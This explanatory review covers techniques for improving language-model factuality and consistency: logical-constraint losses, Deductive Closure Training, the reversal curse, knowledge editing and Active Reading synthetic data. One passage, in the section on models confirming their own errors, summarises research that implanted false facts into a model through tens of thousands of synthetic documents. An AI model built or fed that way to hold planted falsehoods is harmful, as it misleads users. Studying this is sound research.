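The facts and rules for that experiment come from Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues' dataset in *BeliefBank* (2021). They took 1,836 implications, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge, and checked them by hand. They added 388 pairs of categories that exclude each other, such as birds and fish. For each of 85 animals and plants, they labelled some statements by hand and used the rules to label the statements that follow from those. They call the resulting labels "silver" because the rules have exceptions.

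Calanzone and colleagues trained on a smaller part of the dataset, with 1,072 facts about seven subjects, including the albatross, the daffodil and the computer. Applying BeliefBank's general rules to these subjects produced 14,005 specific ones. The training set contained the 796 facts that appear in the first part of some rule. The researchers held back the other 276, which appear only as conclusions. The main test used more than 12,000 facts about the 85 animals and plants, none of which were in the training data.

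BeliefBank's rules produced many of the test labels, so a model that learned the rules perfectly would score well even where a rule is wrong.

### Comparison with a solver

Rules can also be used to correct a model's answers afterwards. Kassner and colleagues collected answers from Macaw, a small question-answering model, and passed them to a solver, a program that changes answers so that they break as few rules as possible while staying close to the originals. Macaw rejected few truths but accepted many falsehoods, such as "a poodle is a bathroom". The solver raised the F1 score from 0.69 to 0.86. F1 here combines the share of accepted statements that are true with the share of true statements that the model accepts. About 90% of the statements in BeliefBank are false, so a model could score about 90% on plain accuracy by rejecting everything.

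ConCoRD, a later system, doesn't need hand-written rules or fine-tuning of the original model (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022, *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*). A second model estimates which of the original model's answers imply or contradict each other, and a solver then chooses a consistent set.

Calanzone and colleagues compared LoCo-LM with ConCoRD only on Macaw, not on Llama 2. LoCo-LM reached an F1 of 0.96 and an implication self-consistency of 0.99, while ConCoRD reached 0.91 on both. The comparison is uneven because LoCo-LM was trained on BeliefBank's rules, while ConCoRD had to estimate the relations.

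Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 796 facts reduced F1 from the original model's 0.81 to 0.03. Most of those facts are false, and the model learned to reject nearly everything. The rules gave LoCo-LM labels for conclusions that the ordinary model never saw. When both methods were trained on a random 10% of all 1,072 facts, including conclusions, ordinary fine-tuning reached 0.91 and LoCo-LM 0.89. With 5%, LoCo-LM reached 0.81 and ordinary fine-tuning 0.72. The rules therefore helped when labelled conclusions were very scarce, but about a hundred labelled facts were enough to remove the advantage.

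LoCo-LM is also faster to run than ConCoRD, since it needs neither the second model nor the solver. Calanzone and colleagues report that answering all the BeliefBank questions took 2,405 seconds, against 3,669 for ConCoRD. Training took 2,124 seconds on a single graphics processor, so the total time saved would exceed the training time during the second run through the questions.

### Results on Llama 2

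Calanzone and colleagues trained one version of Llama 2 7B on negation rules, one on implications with known first parts, and one on both. They averaged the results over four prompt wordings. The implication and negation columns below show self-consistency. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Factuality (F1) | Implication | Negation | Perplexity |
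|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 52 |
| Original, with two examples in the prompt | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 52 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 117 |
| LoCo-LM, negation | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 62 |
| LoCo-LM, implications | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 67 |
| LoCo-LM, both | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 62 |

The version trained on implications got nearly every fact right, but it gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time. Adding the negation rules mostly corrected this but lowered factuality from 0.98 to 0.75. The original Llama 2 70B, a model ten times the size, scored well below that, at 0.47. On the newer Llama 3.1 8B, training on both kinds of rule raised factuality from 0.45 to 0.73 and negation consistency from 0.42 to 0.80.

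Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.76 on implication, the same as the combined LoCo-LM, but only 0.21 on factuality. A consistency score alone is therefore poor evidence that a model is accurate. The ordinary baseline also looks too weak. It trained on the conclusions as well as the other facts, and on Macaw the same approach reached an F1 of 0.97 with three-quarters of that data. Its failure on Llama 2 may be due more to the training settings than to the approach.

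The combined version's perplexity is 19% higher than the original's, so it does lose some fluency, although Calanzone and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't harm it. Ordinary fine-tuning more than doubled the perplexity.

The averages also don't show how much the scores depend on the wording of the prompt. The version trained only on negation scored 0.92 on negation when the permitted answers were "true" and "false", 1.00 with "yes" and "no", 0.01 with "correct" and "incorrect", and zero with "right" and "wrong". The combined version's scores varied much less, from 0.76 to 0.91.

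The published scores for reverse implication are hard to trust. As printed, the formula counts an error when a model rejects "an albatross is not a living thing" and accepts "an albatross is not an organism". Accepting the second statement is a factual mistake, but the two answers together are consistent with the rule that every organism is a living thing. Under this formula, a model that rejects every statement gets a perfect score. The negation-only version scored 1.00 on reverse implication with a factuality of zero when the permitted answers were "right" and "wrong".

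### Transfer to new facts

The BeliefBank results already involve some transfer, because the test subjects were new. Calanzone and colleagues suggest that the transfer worked because the test facts resemble the training facts. In a second experiment, they trained Llama 2 7B on the properties of six broad categories, such as dogs and boats, and asked it about 432 subcategories that should inherit those properties. Factuality rose from 0.21 to 0.72. The original model reached 0.47 when given examples in the prompt.

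A harder test used EntailmentBank, a collection of short scientific arguments. In one, melting is a phase change and the ice melts, so the ice undergoes a phase change. Phase changes do not alter mass, so the mass of the ice stays the same. The researchers took the versions of Llama 2 they had trained on BeliefBank and tested them on 302 such arguments without further training.

The version trained on implications scored 0.98 however many steps the argument had. The original model scored 0.87 on one-step arguments and about 0.6 on those with three or more steps. The combined version stayed close to 0.68, worse than the original on one- and two-step arguments but better on longer ones.

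But every statement in this test is true, and a step counts as broken only if the model accepts the premises but not the conclusion, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 1.00. With "yes" and "no" as the permitted answers, the version trained on implications answered "yes" to 2,557 of the 2,635 statements and gave neither answer to the other 78. The result is weak evidence that the model learned to follow implications. The BeliefBank result is stronger evidence, because a model that always answered "yes" would do badly there.

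### What the penalty leaves out

All these tests ask for one-word answers. Calanzone and colleagues did not measure whether a fine-tuned model writes fewer false statements in free text, such as a description of an albatross. Their rules are also propositional, meaning they connect particular statements and can't contain the word "every". Developers therefore have to copy a general rule for each subject, which produces 169,913 rules for the BeliefBank test subjects alone.

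The semantic loss also multiplies beliefs together as if they were independent. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* that this encourages overconfidence. In their example, a rule forbids a traffic light from showing red and green at once. Suppose a model has no evidence about which light is on. It could reasonably give red and green a 50% chance each and no chance of both together. But if it treats the two lights as independent, those beliefs imply a 25% chance that both are on. Training can remove that chance only by making the model certain, without evidence, that one particular light is off, and a remedy for hallucination should prevent such unfounded certainty.

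Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, blame the bias on training only with examples that satisfy the rule. They represented the two lights with images of handwritten digits, included examples that broke the rule, and did not observe the bias. However, their images showed which lights were on, leaving no uncertainty for the network to represent. LoCo-LM uses the kind of loss they criticise, because it only raises the probability that a rule holds. This probably does little harm when the known facts determine the answer, as they do for an implication whose first part is true. It would matter more for rules that leave several possibilities open.

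### Rules for generated text

Applying the semantic loss to free text raises a computational problem. Each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, so the exact probability that a text obeys a rule is a sum over an enormous number of possible texts. The pseudo-semantic loss, which Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023) present in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, replaces this sum with an approximation around one sample:

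1. Generate a text with the model.
2. Swap each token in turn for each possible alternative, and compute the model's probability for every altered text.
3. Use these figures to find how likely each token is, given all the others in the sample.
4. Treat the positions as independent, and put the probabilities through the rule's circuit.

The loss penalises rule-breaking texts only if they are close to what the model produces. With this loss, a small network solved 28.2% of Sudoku puzzles with ten empty cells, up from 22.4%. On a task of finding routes across a game map, the share of valid routes rose from 76.6% to 79.0%.

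Ahmed and colleagues also trained GPT-2, an early language model, with a rule against a list of offensive words. They generated 25 continuations of each prompt and measured the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. This share fell from 34% with the original model to 10% after training. Fine-tuning on GPT-2's own non-toxic output, without the rule, reduced it to 14%. Perplexity rose from 25.9 to 28.1 with the rule, and slightly more without it.

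None of these experiments tested facts. A program can easily tell whether a text contains a banned word, but a rule about daffodils would require it to recognise every sentence that implies a daffodil is immortal.

### Making violations impossible

*How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2024) presents a constraint layer for models that generate tables of synthetic data, such as medical records. Each row must obey certain inequalities. For example, a patient's highest haemoglobin reading can't be lower than the lowest one. The layer corrects each output before it leaves the model, so unlike a penalty, it rules out violations.

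The layer goes through the columns in a fixed order. For each column, it works out the range that the rules allow, given the values already set, and moves the generated value into that range if it falls outside. Suppose the first column must be at least as large as the second, and the second must exceed 5. The first must then exceed 5 too. If the smallest permitted step above 5 is 0.1, the layer changes the row (7, 3) to (7, 5.1) and the row (3, 3) to (5.1, 5.1). It doesn't change rows that already obey the rules.

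Stoian and colleagues tested five generators on six datasets. In more than half of the 30 combinations, most synthetic rows broke at least one rule. Adding the layer reduced violations to zero in every case. To measure how useful the synthetic rows were, they trained classifiers on them and tested the classifiers on real data. The table gives the classifiers' average F1.

| Generator | Rows breaking a rule, without the layer | F1 without the layer | F1 with the layer added after training | F1 with the layer used in training |
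|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN | 11–100% | 0.463 | 0.462 | 0.483 |
| TableGAN | 5–96% | 0.330 | 0.328 | 0.375 |
| CTGAN | 3–99.9% | 0.517 | 0.512 | 0.516 |
| TVAE | 3–99.9% | 0.497 | 0.495 | 0.507 |
| GOGGLE | 6–78% | 0.344 | 0.348 | 0.409 |

Correcting rows after training hardly affected usefulness. Including the layer during training improved usefulness for four of the five generators, so the networks seem to have learned something from the rules beyond the corrections. Generating 1,000 rows took at most 0.03 seconds longer in all but one case, where it took 0.27 seconds longer.

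This guarantee applies only to numerical columns constrained by linear inequalities, which cannot express whether ordinary prose is true. It also covers only what the rules mention, so a medical record can satisfy every inequality and still describe a patient who never existed. Synthetic data is meant to contain invented patients, but inventing one in answer to a factual question would be a hallucination.

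### Errors in the rules

Penalties and constraint layers both rely on the rules being correct. Even human-checked rules can cause errors when they have exceptions or the wrong weights. In Kassner and colleagues' experiment, Macaw correctly judged "a rat is a cat" to be false, but the solver changed the answer to true. Several weak rules linked cats to properties that Macaw had accepted for rats, such as having a tail, and together they outweighed a strong rule that supported the original answer.

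Writing rules by hand is also slow, so Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (October 2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, tested whether language models could write them from descriptions of 18 tasks, including Sudoku and interpreting road scenes. They built each formula into a hard layer that gives zero probability to any output the formula excludes. The largest of the three models they used to write formulas, gpt-oss-120b, produced a usable one for every task, while olmo3-32b-think failed on six tasks and qwen3-8b on seven. Most of the usable formulas were exactly right.

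One formula by qwen3-8b was so strict that it admitted only 2% of the valid assignments. The resulting system's F1 was 0.11 lower than the 0.81 achieved with the correct formula. The over-strict rule may not account for the whole drop, because the other two models wrote correct formulas for the same task and their systems still scored 0.04 and 0.05 below 0.81. A formula that was too permissive, admitting 1.75 times as many assignments as it should, lowered F1 by at most 0.03.

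Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that training can compensate for a permissive rule, since a network can learn from the data to avoid the extra outputs it allows. Training can't compensate for a hard rule that excludes the right answer. In the terms of Wu and colleagues' proof, such a rule can remove the set of true facts from the concept class, and no amount of data will restore it. A soft penalty like LoCo-LM's is safer when the rules may be wrong, because a wrong rule makes the right answer less likely but still possible.

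## Training on the consequences of known facts: Deductive Closure Training

LoCo-LM needs someone to supply the rules. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024), Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues instead prompt the model to write out what follows from a statement, then train it on the results. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them.

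Ordinary fine-tuning on a fact often doesn't teach a model what follows from it. For example, a model trained on the fact that the British prime minister is Rishi Sunak, not Boris Johnson, may name Sunak correctly but still give Carrie Johnson as the prime minister's wife. The same model can often work out the right answer when the new fact is in its prompt. Deductive Closure Training (DCT) uses this ability to produce training text.

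### Choosing which statements to keep

The method has five steps:

1. Take a seed statement.
2. Prompt the model to write some statements that follow from the seed and some that contradict it.
3. Prompt the model to label every statement, including the seed, as true or false, and record the probability it gives to "true".
4. Find the most probable set of labels that is consistent.
5. Fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true.

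A set of labels is consistent if, when the seed is labelled true, its implications are labelled true and its contradictions false. If the seed is labelled false, the other statements can have either label. As in the semantic loss, the probability of a set of labels is the product of the probabilities of the individual labels.

Suppose a model assigns these invented probabilities. It gives the seed, "Toronto is the capital of Canada", a probability of 0.6. It gives the implication, "Canada's capital is on Lake Ontario", 0.3, and the contradiction, "Ottawa is the capital of Canada", 0.8. Five of the eight possible sets of true-or-false labels are consistent.

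| Toronto is the capital | The capital is on Lake Ontario | Ottawa is the capital | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036 |
| false | true | true | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.096 |
| false | true | false | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.024 |
| false | false | true | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224 |
| false | false | false | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.056 |

If each statement were labelled separately, the statements that Toronto and Ottawa are the capital of Canada would both be labelled true. In the most probable consistent set of labels, the Toronto statement is false, so the model drops that statement, which was its own seed, and trains on the one about Ottawa.

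The same procedure can also keep a falsehood, because checking for consistency exposes an error only when the model assigns a low probability to what follows from it. If the three probabilities were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the labels in the first row would have the highest score, 0.378, and the model would train on two false statements.

### Where the seeds come from

To bring known facts into training, developers take seeds from a trusted source and fix their labels as true. Step 4 then only discards statements that conflict with the seed.

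The model can also write the seeds itself, so that training adds no new information. Akyürek and colleagues prove that this can still help with a given question if the seeds that lead the model to the question are correct with probability at least p, and if showing the model a correct seed multiplies its chance of answering correctly by at least 1/p on average.

Suppose p is 0.8 and the model answers the question correctly 40% of the time. A correct seed must then raise its accuracy to at least 50%. If a correct seed raises accuracy to 60%, the trained model will be right at least 48% of the time (0.8 × 60%). The proof covers a simplified version of DCT with unlimited seeds and no consistency step, and it gives no guarantee for questions on which the model's seeds are mostly wrong.

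### Results on judging claims

All the DCT experiments used Llama-2-7B. The first test was CREAK, a collection of claims about people, places and things that the model must label as true or false. For this test, Akyürek and colleagues also trained the model on rejected statements, with "false" as the target answer.

| Training | Statements written by the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, with a few labelled examples in the prompt | – | 71.7% |
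| Model's own seeds only | 93 | 80.0% |
| DCT from its own seeds, without the consistency step | 586 | 77.5% |
| DCT from its own seeds | 586 | 83.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on 20 labelled claims | – | 77.2% |
| DCT from the true claims among those 20 | 40 | 80.6% |
| Both kinds of seed together | 586 | 84.9% |

The consistency step is clearly useful, since accuracy was six points lower without it. The evidence that the implications themselves help is weaker, because training on the model's own seeds alone gave most of the improvement, and the further rise from 80.0% to 83.5% was not statistically significant. Some of the gain may come from practice at labelling claims.

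A second test used 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". The share of pairs in which the model judged both claims true fell from 34.4% to 19.2%, but training on the seeds alone reduced it almost as much, to 20.4%. The published figures imply that the share in which it judged both false rose from 18.4% to 27.6%, so part of the improvement came from rejecting more claims. The model labelled both claims correctly in 49.6% of pairs, up from 36.8%.

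The model's implications are often wrong. Akyürek and colleagues checked 100 implications and contradictions by hand and found 74 valid. An optional double-check, which prompts the model to confirm each relation, kept 33 of them, of which 27 were valid. It removed 20 invalid statements, but also 47 valid ones.

These tests measure how well a model judges claims, and the other DCT experiments use short answers, so none of the experiments shows whether the model would write fewer falsehoods in a long text. They also cover only one layer of implications, although the method could in principle derive further consequences from each implication.

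### When a model confirms its own errors

Later work supports the idea that a model can learn from its own consistency. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has a model label a dataset, corrects labels that conflict, and splits the data into parts. It then relabels each part with a model trained on the others, and repeats the process. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that such methods have matched fine-tuning on true labels, and proves that they succeed when the model's initial beliefs are close to the process that generates the data. This condition resembles the first one in the DCT proof.

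Reinforcement learning shows what can happen when a model trains on its own judgments for longer. In one common approach, the model answers a problem many times and receives a reward for each answer that matches the majority. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such rewards, describes an experiment in which only 37% of the majority answers were right at first. Even so, 92% of the decisions to reward or not reward an answer were correct, because most wrong answers differed from the wrong majority answer and received no reward.

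As training continues, the answers become more alike and this protection disappears. In one run covered by the review, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), performance also improved and then collapsed, but it remained stable when the researchers masked the wrong labels. The review concludes that techniques without an outside signal can delay collapse but can't correct a systematically wrong majority. In one study, using true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

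DCT avoids this loop because it labels its statements once, before fine-tuning. It can still make an existing error more persistent. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, using 40,000 synthetic documents for each one. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The tests included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The model generally applied plausible falsehoods in such tasks, and mostly kept them even when the prompt warned that its recent training was false. Claims that contradicted basic science held up less well. Varied, consistent text can therefore establish a falsehood as well as a truth, so the source of the seeds is crucial.

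### The reversal curse

A model trained on "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence" often fails to name Karen Lawrence's child. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse in 2023. After ordinary fine-tuning on such facts, Llama-2-7B correctly answered 95.3% of questions in the trained direction and 2.2% in reverse. DCT raised reverse accuracy to 48.3% but lowered forward accuracy to 87.9%.

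The prompt didn't request reversals, but the model wrote one for 22% of the parent statements. The gains were smaller for facts that link a person to a description. Reverse accuracy rose from 3.7% to 10.7% when the training sentence began with the person, and from 3.0% to 15.7% when it began with the description.

The next-token loss explains much of the problem. Training on the original sentence teaches the model to predict "Karen" after "Jennifer", but never "Jennifer" after "Karen". In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods that overcome the curse by hiding words and having the model restore them. When they stopped hiding the name that the reversed question asks for, reverse accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets where they tried this. The model's internal representations of a fact and its reverse were also far apart,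 as if it had stored two separate facts. DCT probably works the same way, by supplying the second fact.

Models have much less trouble when the facts are in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on reversed facts about invented celebrities by having it choose among names. Accuracy was near zero after fine-tuning on the dataset, but the model was almost always right when the whole dataset was in the prompt. Fine-tuning worked about as well as prompting when the training data also included inferences drawn from the dataset, which supports the central idea of DCT.

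The reversal curse is milder for facts that large models learned in pretraining, perhaps because web text states many of them in both directions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models tested could recognise answers they failed to recall.

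### Spreading a new fact to its consequences

Developers can also use DCT to update a model. The MQuAKE benchmark tests this with invented changes, called edits, and questions that use an edit as one step. For example, one edit associates the basketball player Chauncey Billups with pesäpallo, a Finnish form of baseball. A question might then be "In which country did Chauncey Billups's sport originate?"

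Akyürek and colleagues tried two prompts. They used the first to request five implications of the edit. They used the second to request five related facts, such as where pesäpallo is popular, and then conclusions that combined those facts with the edit. They turned the results into questions and answers for fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy on MQuAKE's multi-step questions.

| Method | 10 edits | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
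|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.7% | 9.0% | 5.5% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| DCT, implications | 20.0% | 20.5% | 14.0% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| DCT, related facts first | 41.7% | 29.4% | 25.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| DCT, both sets | 30.0% | 35.6% | 15.6% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

The figures for 10 edits are imprecise because each run had only about 30 questions, but the decline with more edits is clear. With 1,000 edits, the best version of DCT was only four points ahead of MeLLo, a system that stores the edits in an external memory and leaves the model unchanged. Faults in the benchmark may explain part of the decline. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that edits meant for other questions made 998 of the official answers wrong in a 3,000-question version of MQuAKE.

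The generated text was also unreliable. A hand count found that only 30% of the plain implications and 36% of those written from related facts followed strictly from the edit, although most were plausible. From the edit about Billups, the model generated the claim that he was born in Finland. This doesn't follow from his playing a Finnish sport, so DCT had added a hallucination to its own training data.

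*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning to improve the implications a model writes. The method, SEAL, rewards the model for writing text that raises its accuracy after fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B answered 33.5% of questions about a passage correctly after training on the passage alone, 39.7% after adding its own implications, and 47.0% with SEAL. SEAL still reached 43.8% when the researchers trained on 200 passages together. However, these questions test recall of a passage, which is easier than combining an edit with other knowledge. The reward is also slow to compute, because each candidate text needs its own round of fine-tuning and testing, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Implications may not be the best format either, since *New News* (2025) found that question-answer pairs written by the model taught it new facts better than implications or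 paraphrases did.

*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest sign of progress on multi-step questions. The researchers wrote a short news story around each edit and had Qwen3-32B generate questions that needed the edit as an intermediate step. The model answered the questions with the story in its prompt, and a copy learned to give the same answers, usually without seeing the story. After training on all the edits together, the copy correctly answered 89.0% of MQuAKE's multi-step questions, compared with 23.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. These figures aren't comparable with DCT's, because the researchers had removed invalid edits and questions that the original model couldn't answer.

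Accuracy fell to 43.6% when the prompt included an instruction to reason step by step. In some cases the reasoning stated an edit correctly, then labelled it fictional and returned to the old fact. Training on reasoning as well as answers raised accuracy to 83.0%. The problem is partly due to MQuAKE's implausible edits, such as making Swedish the official language of Japan. On more realistic updates, such as a new company chief, ordinary fine-tuning reached 86.5% and the new method reached 93.8%. On questions that combined two or three updates, ordinary fine-tuning reached only 36.5%, compared with 71.9% for the new method.

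Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, adjusts the model's internal state instead of writing out consequences. Suppose an edit changes a woman's citizenship to Japanese, and a question asks for the head of state of her country. Shi found that a fine-tuned model can name Japan when asked directly, but that its internal state at the words "her country" still resembles the state for the old country. Shi therefore adds a term to the loss that moves this state towards the one the original model has when it reads "Japan". Across three models, this raised accuracy on such questions from about 30% to between 62% and 71%, which is higher than the original models achieved with their own facts. But the main experiments trained a separate set of added parameters for each case, so they don't show that the method works for a thousand edits in one model.

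The scaling problem has therefore eased for accuracy, but not for the amount of training text. DCT prompted for five implications per edit, while Gao and colleagues prompted for 30 to 40 questions per MQuAKE edit, though half as many worked nearly as well. The extra text helps only with the facts it covers. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, added written-out inferences for one dataset and found no measurable benefit on a second dataset that the model had learned without them. Training the model to reason before answering did help on the second dataset, although pure reversals remained difficult.

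## Teaching a reference work with synthetic text: Active Reading

Active Reading, a method from Meta, starts from whole documents rather than the single statements used in Deductive Closure Training. Its largest experiment covered all of Wikipedia. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2026) prompt a model to suggest ways of studying a document, then to write training text using each one. Meta released a first version of the paper in 2025, together with a trained model and a trillion tokens of synthetic text.

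### Why one reading is not enough

A model that trains on a document once sees each fact in a single wording. It can lower its loss by learning to predict that wording, without becoming able to give the fact in answer to a question. Repeating the document mostly makes the model better at reciting it. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) states that a model has to train on hundreds to thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it. The web supplies this variety for linear algebra, through lecture notes, forum discussions and program code, but not for a new field of mathematics that only a few textbooks describe.

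Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B directly on 265 articles and short books, and it then answered questions about them less accurately than before. Models can also fail to learn facts that probably appeared several times in their training data. Every major language model has trained on Wikipedia, but Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered only 7.4% of a set of obscure questions based on it.

### From a document to training text

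Active Reading has two stages. In the first, the model receives a document and generates strategies specific to it for learning and remembering everything it contains. For a page listing the winners of the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, the strategies included a timeline, a song, and associations between the winners and other people or events. In the second, the model receives the document again with one of the strategies and applies that strategy to it. Each result becomes a training document.

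In a task-specific version, the first prompt also describes the test. For a trivia competition, for example, the model writes questions that cover the whole document and then a study strategy for each one.

Suppose an invented document reads "Marta Quill designed the Orrin lighthouse, which opened in 1874. A storm destroyed it in 1902." Three strategies might produce the following text.

| Strategy | Training text |
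|---|---|
| Timeline | 1874: The Orrin lighthouse, designed by Marta Quill, opens. 1902: A storm destroys it after 28 years. |
| Self-testing | Who designed the lighthouse that a storm destroyed in 1902? Marta Quill. |
| Association | Picture a quill pen drawing a beam of light. The architect of the Orrin lighthouse was Marta Quill. |

Unlike the original sentence, the self-testing and association texts mention the lighthouse before its designer, which helps avoid the reversal curse. The timeline adds the 28 years, which the document implies but doesn't state.

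### Results on a small collection

Lin and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Their SimpleWikiQA set contains the 3,449 SimpleQA questions with a Wikipedia page among their references, and they trained the model on text generated from those pages. They did the same for FinanceBench, a set of 10,231 questions about companies' financial filings. For comparison, they also trained on the raw documents, on paraphrases, and on synthetic questions with answers. Each kind of synthetic text came to about 4 billion words. Each run used about 10 billion tokens, a tenth of them from ordinary pretraining text.

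The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The extraction questions mainly require a fact from a filing, while the full FinanceBench also includes calculation and reasoning.

| Llama 3.1 8B | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, extraction | FinanceBench, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Raw documents | 15.9 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 | 17.6 |
| Synthetic questions | 47.9 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
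| Active Reading, general | 63.3 | 66.2 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, task-specific | 66.3 | 61.5 | 25.2 |
| No further training, document in the prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 | 44.4 |

Active Reading scored four times as high on SimpleWikiQA as ordinary fine-tuning on the raw documents. Describing the test to the model made little difference, and on FinanceBench the version without the description did slightly better. The trained model also matched the untrained one with the right document in its prompt. That score is easy to match because a small base model often fails to find an answer in its prompt, whereas Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 90.6% with the document.

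These conditions are favourable because the training documents were exactly the ones that contained the answers. The test therefore measures how well a model can learn a chosen set of documents.

Lin and colleagues also trained a 70B model on text it had written itself, and it reached 77.1%. How much it gained is unclear, because they list its score before this training as 75.8%. That is implausible for answers from memory, given that the much larger Llama 405B scored 17.1% on SimpleQA. The 75.8% figure may come from a test with the document in the prompt.

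The simpler methods gained less from additional text. Paraphrases soon stopped improving accuracy, and synthetic questions did well at first but then levelled off. With Active Reading, accuracy was still rising at 4 billion words.

### Why variety helps

Active Reading taught the model more than synthetic questions did, even though synthetic questions covered more of the answers than any other method. Its advantage therefore doesn't seem to come from containing more answers. Lin and colleagues measured coverage by having a 70B model judge whether the synthetic text answered 100 questions. All the methods covered most of the answers after 75 passages per document.

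The researchers therefore credit the variety of Active Reading's texts. They found that synthetic texts made from the same document shared many more word sequences when they were paraphrases or questions than when they were Active Reading texts. This is only a correlation, but experiments with other methods also suggest that variety helps.

Yang and colleagues' method, EntiGraph, produces varied text by combining the people, places and concepts in a document. A model lists them, then writes about how each pair and each group of three are related. Twenty items give 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Using GPT-4 Turbo, the researchers turned 1.3 million tokens of articles and books into 455 million. Training on the result raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on four-option questions from 39.5% to 56.2%. Adding more paraphrases instead helped much less.

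EntiGraph adds no facts beyond those in its source, so the gain needs explaining. Yang and colleagues model it as a network of relations, in which a language model knows only the relations it has seen written out. If the source connects A with B and B with C, the synthetic text can state the connection between A and C. Each round of generation writes out the path between two randomly chosen names. A relation that has probability a of appearing in any one round is still missing after t rounds with probability

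(1 − a)ᵗ

With a = 1%, the chance that the relation is still missing is 37% after 100 rounds and under 1% after 500. With a = 0.01%, the chance is still 95% after 500 rounds. So accuracy rises quickly while the common relations are being added, then more slowly, and stops rising once the text contains everything the source implies. A curve of this form closely fits EntiGraph's measured accuracy. In the range the researchers tested, each doubling of the synthetic text added roughly the same number of percentage points to accuracy.

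In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model has to devise its own strategies. Their method, also called SPA, uses seven fixed prompts written by people to generate key concepts, a mind map, implications, probing questions, case studies, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher's explanation. The table compares accuracy after training on equal amounts of synthetic text.

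| Test and trained model | Tokens | Synthetic questions | EntiGraph | Active Reading | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, Qwen2.5-7B | 120 million | 89.6% | – | 90.3% | 91.3% |
| QuALITY, Llama 3 8B | 455 million | 52.3% | 56.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| MultiHop-RAG, Qwen2.5-7B | 15 million | – | 85.4% | 83.3% | 86.6% |
| MultiHop-RAG, Llama 3 8B | 15 million | – | 84.3% | 84.4% | 88.4% |

SPA did best each time, and on QuALITY, the collection that Yang and colleagues used, Active Reading did slightly worse than plain synthetic questions. In five QuALITY documents, Tang and colleagues found that many of the strategies the model devised barely improved on the untrained model or made it worse. Good fixed prompts can therefore replace the first stage of Active Reading, at least for small collections. The tests used at most 455 million tokens, so they don't show whether seven prompts would still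 provide enough variety at 4 billion words.

The same experiments show that synthetic text works less well when it lacks variety. SEAL, which rewards a model for writing useful implications, reached only 74.2% on SQuAD with 120 million tokens, while simple paraphrases reached 86.9%. SEAL's output was so repetitive that a compression program shrank it to about a nineteenth of its size, compared with about a quarter for text from SPA and Active Reading.

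Even varied text gives diminishing returns. With SPA, the model scored 87.7% on SQuAD after training on 22 million tokens, and about five times as much text added only 3.6 points. The final score nearly matched the 91.4% the original model scored with the passages in its prompt.

### All of Wikipedia

The pages behind SimpleWikiQA make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added text from other articles, the model recalled the original facts less well. Recall dropped substantially when they expanded the collection 16-fold, although it still covered less than 2% of Wikipedia.

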